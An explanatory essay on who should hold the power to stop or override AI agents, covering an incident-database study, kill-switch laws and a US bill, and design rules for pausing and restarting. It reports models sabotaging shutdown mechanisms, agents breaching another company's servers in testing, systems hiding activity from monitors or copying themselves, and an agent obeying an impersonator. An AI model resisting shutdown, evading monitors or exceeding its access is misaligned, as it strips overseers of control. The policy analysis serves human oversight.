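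A small deployer may not be able to afford an audit every time it changes a setting. It could instead mark each entry as audited, tested by its own staff or only stated. In the example, the deployer would have to mark most of the model developer's column as "only stated", including the number of orders its filters had affected.

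## Who should hold the power to override AI agents

A register can show who holds an override, but not whether they are the right people to hold it. Perez, a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase "kill switch" obscures this question because it makes stopping a machine sound like a problem for engineers. Any rule for stopping a dangerous system has to settle four matters:

- what people can interrupt, at which point, how fast and with what harm to others
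- who may interrupt it, and against whose objections
- what evidence justifies a stop
- whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest one

An escalator is a simple case. Anyone may press the red button to stop the steps, and the danger is in plain view and takes no training to recognize. Even so, when an escalator near Boston trapped a man in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat, riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

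A chemical plant is harder to stop, because cutting the power can cause the accident the operators want to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. Stopping an AI agent can cause both problems, as the order for 60 chairs showed.

An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use.

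Perez argues that a model only produces output, and an ordinary program has to turn that output into an email or a payment. Whoever controls the program can revoke its passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. This is a good reason to put the override outside the model, but such an override would not help if the model had already copied itself to a computer that nobody was watching.

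### What happened in 1,213 incidents

To find out how people stop harmful AI in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded what had stopped each system, whether anything could have, and what was missing if nothing could. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

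In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

A kill switch in the strict sense therefore accounts for only 13% of the stops. Institutions made the rest.

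The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot knocked into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case still counts among the 972. Systems that somebody stopped in time may also never appear in the database, because it collects things that went wrong.

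In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody had a usable stop and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had one ready. Perez finds that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126, and concludes that for most harms the gap is in the law.

The result is the opposite for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases. But Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic. Only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, so this is very little evidence about agents that write code or make purchases.

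The split between legal and technical gaps is also the least certain part of the study. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. No such figure exists for the choice between "legal" and "technical". Perez also decided in advance to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and accepts that a reader who stressed how hard such content is to screen would class many of these cases as technical.

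Two models can make the same mistake, too. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both had agreed and changed five.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents were classified as a system resisting attempts to stop it. One was Grok repeatedly bringing up South Africa in May 2025, which xAI blamed on a person who had changed the chatbot's instructions. If xAI was right, a person overrode the system and others were slow to undo the change, so the case is a poor example of a machine resisting human control.

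### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only three of the seven, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or a customer's right to use it. Thirteen of the 40 documents are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share with a binding requirement to seven out of 28, or a quarter.

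Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to give a human overseer a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, which for a purchasing agent might mean that no order remains open. The company using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button, but national authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use, and the company can have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can separately require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. Article 14 has the same delayed start as the disclosure duties in Article 13.

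In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one that the company does not have. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

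China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under measures from 2023, a company must stop its service from generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem. Since July 2026, providers of human-like AI companions must also limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and must keep the records. The duty to keep records is unusual and sensible, because a sudden stop can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Vietnam's law goes furthest, because after a serious incident the authorities can suspend or recall a system without waiting to see whether the company acts.

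The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI system, which is why the order behind Fable 5's withdrawal relied on export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, would create one. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An emergency order would work like this:

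1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down.
3. The company obeys, preserves the model's weights and records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has done so.
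4. The department checks by audit or inspection.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary does not suspend the order, and if no answer comes within five days, the request fails.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown, a system hiding its activity from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the targets as systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the loss-of-control trigger has no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, it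 might cover an agent that furnished a whole office without being asked.

The bill is too narrow in another respect. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but a bill prompted by this incident should not leave its coverage of such cases in doubt.

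Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised a different objection, that a clever model may copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. The bill makes sabotage of a shutdown grounds for an order, but the order goes to the company whose shutdown has just failed. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, chips or power supply that models run on.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

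### Comparing the possible holders

The laws mostly give the first decision to companies. The table compares them with the alternatives.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Exposure to coercion | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Seconds to hours | Knows the model, but little about each task | Sells the model and competes with some of its users | Governments and attackers | Weak unless a law requires reports |
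| Deployer | Usually at once | Knows the task and tools, but cannot inspect the model | Loses income from a stop, and may earn commissions | Courts, suppliers and large customers | Contracts with customers |
| User | As soon as the user notices | Knows what the agent was supposed to do | May ignore harm to others | Scammers and impersonators | Bears the cost of a mistaken stop |
| Independent council | Hours to days | Depends on what companies reveal | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Threats, lawsuits and deception of members | Elections or removal |
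| Regulator or court | Hours at best, often months | Needs evidence from companies | Political or trade aims | Political pressure and lobbying | Appeals and legislatures |
| Several together | Fast if any one may stop, slow if all must agree | Widest, if they share it | Interests may offset each other | Harder to coerce all, easier to impersonate one | Blurred unless each has a defined duty |

A developer can cut off its own model faster than anyone else can, but it would be judging its own product. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had rolled back one model's training in February and frozen part of its training work in April, neither of which it had announced at the time. Those decisions were cautious, but outsiders would have been equally unaware of a reckless one. Perez found that none of the company policies in the survey required the ability to halt a model already in use. OpenAI's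 Control Room, which the company described a month later, is for models in training or testing.

Developers need not lose the override, because nobody else could replace it. A law can let them keep it but limit their discretion by requiring them to record each use and obey valid outside orders. Evidence remains a problem. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to obscure evidence.

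Deployers can see what an agent is doing for a particular customer, but they can't look inside the model, so they may not know that a small fault is a sign of a larger one. An airline doesn't build its aircraft either, but it has engineers who can challenge the manufacturer, which a small software company does not. EU law can even move duties towards the weaker party, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, although the original developer may still run the model. Still, a deployer can stop an agent without understanding why it ordered 60 chairs. Deployers' limited knowledge is a reason to confine their power to their own services, which they know best.

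Users have the best claim to stop an agent that is spending their money, but they may not notice in time or may not act. Perez cites a finding that even trained pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Better instructions may help, and a visible button costs little. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign about the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked.

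A stop button that only users can press also leaves bystanders unable to stop the agent. Perez imagines an agent that overheats an oven while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. Physical systems need a switch that anyone present can use.

An independent council would have less interest in keeping an agent running. Arbitrum's council, the closest model in the blockchain cases, could take a thief's ether because its members' signatures directly controlled the contracts. A council for AI agents would lack that control. It would have to tell companies what to do and rely on them for information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Evaluators could give a council the information it lacks, but not the power to act on it. A council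 is therefore better suited to deciding whether to restart a system or change it permanently, since a few days' delay does less harm in those decisions.

Regulators and courts made 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's study, or 41%, and they can compel unwilling companies to comply. A government could use this power for its own ends, and outsiders could not rule that out for the order on Fable 5 because of its secrecy. That risk calls for a better law, since a government without one can still improvise, as it did in this case. Anthropic, which opposed the order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

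Perez prefers to divide the power. Every company that controls part of an agent system would have to maintain a way to stop its part, and a public agency could order cloud hosts and similar companies to act in an emergency. The companies would agree on a joint plan before the agent went into service. Critics can point to the coalition of security companies and internet registries that tried to contain the Conficker computer worm of 2008. One participant said the coalition could not force its members to do anything because they would leave. A binding plan would solve that problem within one country, but agents often rely on companies in several countries.

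Several regulators can also correct for one that hesitates. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe's regulator on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing is based, followed on 13 March.

On this comparison, no single holder should have every power. Users and deployers are best placed to stop the agents they run, developers to cut off the model, and public bodies to compel a company that refuses to act. Keeping so many holders from interfering with each other is harder, and three design rules are meant to solve this.

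### Let many pause, but few alter or restart

Railways have long used a version of this rule. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway required drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels. Many people could therefore stop a train. A driver who heard a detonator had to stop, then proceed with caution and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

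The case for the rule is that a missed danger usually costs more than a needless pause. Suppose that five parties can each pause an agent, and that each has a 40% chance of missing a real emergency and a 2% chance each year of pausing without good reason. If they act independently:

chance that all five miss the emergency = 0.4⁵ ≈ 1%

chance of at least one needless pause in a year = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

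With one holder, the risks would be 40% and 2%. Having five holders instead reduces the first risk by 39 percentage points and raises the second by less than eight. The benefit would be smaller in practice because the five parties may rely on the same information from the developer and all miss the same emergency.

Needless pauses often do little harm. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A prank that paused an agent buying chairs would be similarly minor, but one that paused an agent monitoring patients or balancing an electricity grid could injure people.

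A well-meant stop can do even more harm. In July 2013 a fire broke out on the locomotive of a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut off its fuel and turned off the breakers in the cab, following the railway's instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and too few hand brakes were on to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Anyone allowed to pause an AI agent needs to know what depends on it, or the pause mechanism has to keep those things safe.

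The rule also depends on knowing who is asking. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. A system that strictly followed the rule would have let him, at most, pause the agent.

Where an immediate stop is dangerous, designers can make the control send a request to stop instead. On modern London Underground trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next station. This is safer only if someone responds. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

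### The wider the effect, the broader the consent

A manager can act alone to stop the firm's own agent, but a change that affects every customer should need wider approval. That requirement works well for changes that can wait, such as new instructions about which suppliers to favor.

Requiring broader consent for wider stops works badly in an emergency that affects everyone, because the response to the largest danger would take the longest to approve. A workable version lets a small group make a wide stop first and requires broad consent to continue it. The vote on continuing it must include an option to lift the stop, which Sui's validators did not have when they voted on the money they had already frozen.

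The rule also depends on knowing in advance how many people an override will affect. The order on Fable 5 cut off far more people than intended. If officials had been required to seek consent in proportion to the intended effect, they would have asked too few people.

The people harmed may have no say either way. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew it and issued a second order to the same effect. One study that Perez cites links the halt to about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, though it is hard to separate the effect of the halt from that of the spill itself. Most of those workers had no connection with the failed rig. A regulator that shut down every agent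 built on a model because one had misbehaved could similarly harm firms whose agents were working safely.

### Make emergency powers expire

Perez recommends that an emergency order state its reasons, set the conditions for restarting, and lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The US Clean Air Act already limits some emergency orders to 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets neither an expiry date for orders nor a rule for restarting, so a company would have to prove an order wrong to end it, instead of the government having to justify renewing it.

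For a known defect, proof of a repair is a better condition for lifting a stop order than a fixed date, because the danger may outlast the order. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 616 days, until Boeing had a repair that every aircraft had to receive before flying again. Under a 60-day limit, the regulator would have had to renew the order ten times, and forgetting once could have put unsafe aircraft back in service.

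Renewal can also become a habit. Elem and Talmon note that some Israeli laws remain valid only while the country's state of emergency continues, which gives the government a reason to renew the emergency even without a threat. Companies that built their products around a "temporary" filter on an AI model would create the same pressure to renew it. An authority can also avoid an expiry date by issuing a new order, much as the Interior Department replaced its blocked order.

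These problems are smaller if the emergency holder's power to decide expires at a deadline but the system does not restart automatically. Before the deadline, the case would pass to a slower and more independent body, which could lift the stop, continue it or set conditions.

Some engineers propose the reverse, chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their permission. A forgotten renewal would then stop a dangerous system instead of releasing it, but it would also stop every safe system on those chips. Whoever issued the permissions would hold an override over all of these systems.

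### Could an AI hold the power?

All of these arrangements assume that people have the last word. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep it. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, which competes with both companies. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

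Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The executives' public positions were closer than the headline suggests, since none of them argued for giving up control. They may differ more about how much to delegate. Amodei's distinction helps with the question of delegation, but it doesn't settle who holds the override, because a passenger can let a car do all the driving and still want a way to stop it.

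The line between a task and a power is also not always clear. AI systems, such as the model that monitors OpenAI's training runs, already help decide when to stop other AI systems. This is acceptable under the first design rule if the monitor can only pause a run and people decide whether to restart it. Perez sets a firmer limit for the agent being stopped, which should not be able to judge whether a valid stop order applies to it or to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.
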